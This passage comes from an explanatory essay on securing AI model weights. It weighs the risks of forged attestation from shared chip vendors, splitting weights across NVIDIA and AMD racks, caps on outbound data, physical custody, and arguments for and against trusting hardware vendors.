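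The 0.01% figure is probably too optimistic because some events could affect both vendors at once. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of such an event, and each vendor's total risk is still 1%. The chance that both fail is then:

P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%

Here 0.009009 is each vendor's remaining chance of failing by itself. A shared event with a 1 in 1,000 chance makes a double failure eleven times as likely.

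Several vendors' protections could fail from the same cause. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are subject to the same government. AMD and NVIDIA both sign reports with P-384, so one mathematical discovery could break both. TEE.fail used the same kind of equipment against Intel and AMD. If several vendors adopt Caliptra, a flaw in its permanent boot code could appear in all their chips. The shared open code may well still make each vendor safer, because many more people will have looked for flaws in it.

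### Why both reports must describe one machine

The calculation for requiring both vendors assumes that the attacker has to forge two reports. If the service doesn't check that the reports belong together, the attacker can forge one and obtain the other from genuine hardware elsewhere. Then only one vendor has to fail, and the risk returns to at least 1%.

The two reports usually come from a CPU and a GPU, because a server doesn't combine Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail showed that an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also forge the link between it and the GPU's report. The second report therefore adds real protection only if the service can check the GPU against a record of the fleet's GPUs and the server each one is in.

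Checking a second vendor's attestation report protects only the release of the key. Once the weights are decrypted, a flaw in either the CPU or the GPU could expose them in memory. If each chip had a 1% chance of such a flaw, the combined risk would be about 2%, no matter how many reports the service had checked.

Some new racks, such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios, use CPUs and GPUs from the same company. A verifier can collect one report from the CPU and another from the GPU, but that company's root key could be enough to forge both.

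### Split the weights between vendors

A large model often runs on several machines, each holding part of the weights. If four servers each hold a quarter of a one-terabyte model, someone who breaks into one gets 250 gigabytes and can't run the complete model. But if all four use the same vendor's chips, a key stolen from that vendor works against all of them.

A developer could instead put half of the model's layers on an NVIDIA rack and the other half on an AMD rack, with a different data key for each. With the same independent 1% risks, the chance of losing at least one half is still about 2%, but the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Unlike a second attestation report, this also helps after the key release, because neither vendor's hardware holds the whole model in readable form.

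This design would have considerable drawbacks. The racks would have to exchange intermediate results for every token of output, engineers would have to maintain software for two kinds of GPU, and an outage in either rack would stop the service. Each half would also need its own loader, release service and staff to run them, or an attacker could steal both halves through whatever was shared. A thief who got only half the model could still try to train replacements for the missing layers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this design on a frontier model, so it needs investigation before anyone depends on it.

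### Limit outbound data and control the building

A limit on outbound data works even if every attestation report is false. Its strength depends on how much data the service has to send. Suppose 10,000 customers each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. That is 4 megabytes a second, so a thief who took over the entire connection would need almost three days to copy a terabyte. Using a tenth of the connection, which customers might not notice, would take about a month.

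The limit on outgoing data needs to be outside the machines that hold the weights, and preferably shouldn't depend on software. Gloria Z observes that a cable's physical capacity caps how much data can leave, even if somebody breaks the security rules, and a slow cable has no signing key to steal. The encrypted files have to stay behind the same limit, or a thief would only need to get the data key out.

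Physical custody deals with attacks that the chip vendors exclude. According to elsiejang1, RAND's requirements for Security Level 4 include a trusted execution environment with protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted that NVIDIA's H100 didn't provide it. Guards, locked racks and inspections can partly make up for the missing protection. But the developer loses much of the flexibility of renting servers, and vetting the technicians who enter the building becomes more important.

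### The case for trusting vendors, and the case against

Trask and colleagues consider trust in the CPU vendor unavoidable because the vendor's closed firmware is on the machine anyway and its root key signs the attestation report. A developer that doesn't use attestation still runs its model on chips from NVIDIA or another company, and a backdoor in those chips could expose the model weights. Attestation adds the risk of forged reports, but it takes access away from cloud administrators and many of the developer's own employees, who far outnumber the people with access to a vendor's root key. A vendor caught helping to steal a customer's model would also lose business worth much more than most models.

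Gloria Z accepts much of this but argues that, without a way to audit the hardware, attestation only moves trust to the hardware's makers. Customers can't inspect how a vendor designs and manufactures a chip or generates its keys. An auditor could inspect the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country to verify an international AI treaty, where governments would have strong reasons to cheat.

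Most developers have an easier problem than treaty inspectors because they can choose who runs their servers. The case for trusting vendors is convincing for models that criminals or a dishonest administrator might steal, but weaker for the few that a powerful state might spend years trying to get. Trask and colleagues ask whether the cloud provider and the manufacturer have enough reason to collude, but a spy agency that steals AMD's keys doesn't need AMD's cooperation. The same few root keys would also help it attack many developers, so they are worth more effort to steal than any one company's password.

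RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step for protecting weights, but RAND attached conditions. At Security Level 4, the weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the trusted execution environment and never leaves it. This would remove the central service that hands out a data key, but protecting the weights would still depend on the vendor, because whoever sends them to a new machine has to decide whether it is genuine, normally by checking its attestation report.

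Open designs such as Caliptra could weaken the objection about auditing, though customers still can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny differences between chips, so a vendor wouldn't have to generate a secret and put it in the chip. Someone would still have to certify that the resulting key belongs to a genuine chip, and at present that would be the vendor.
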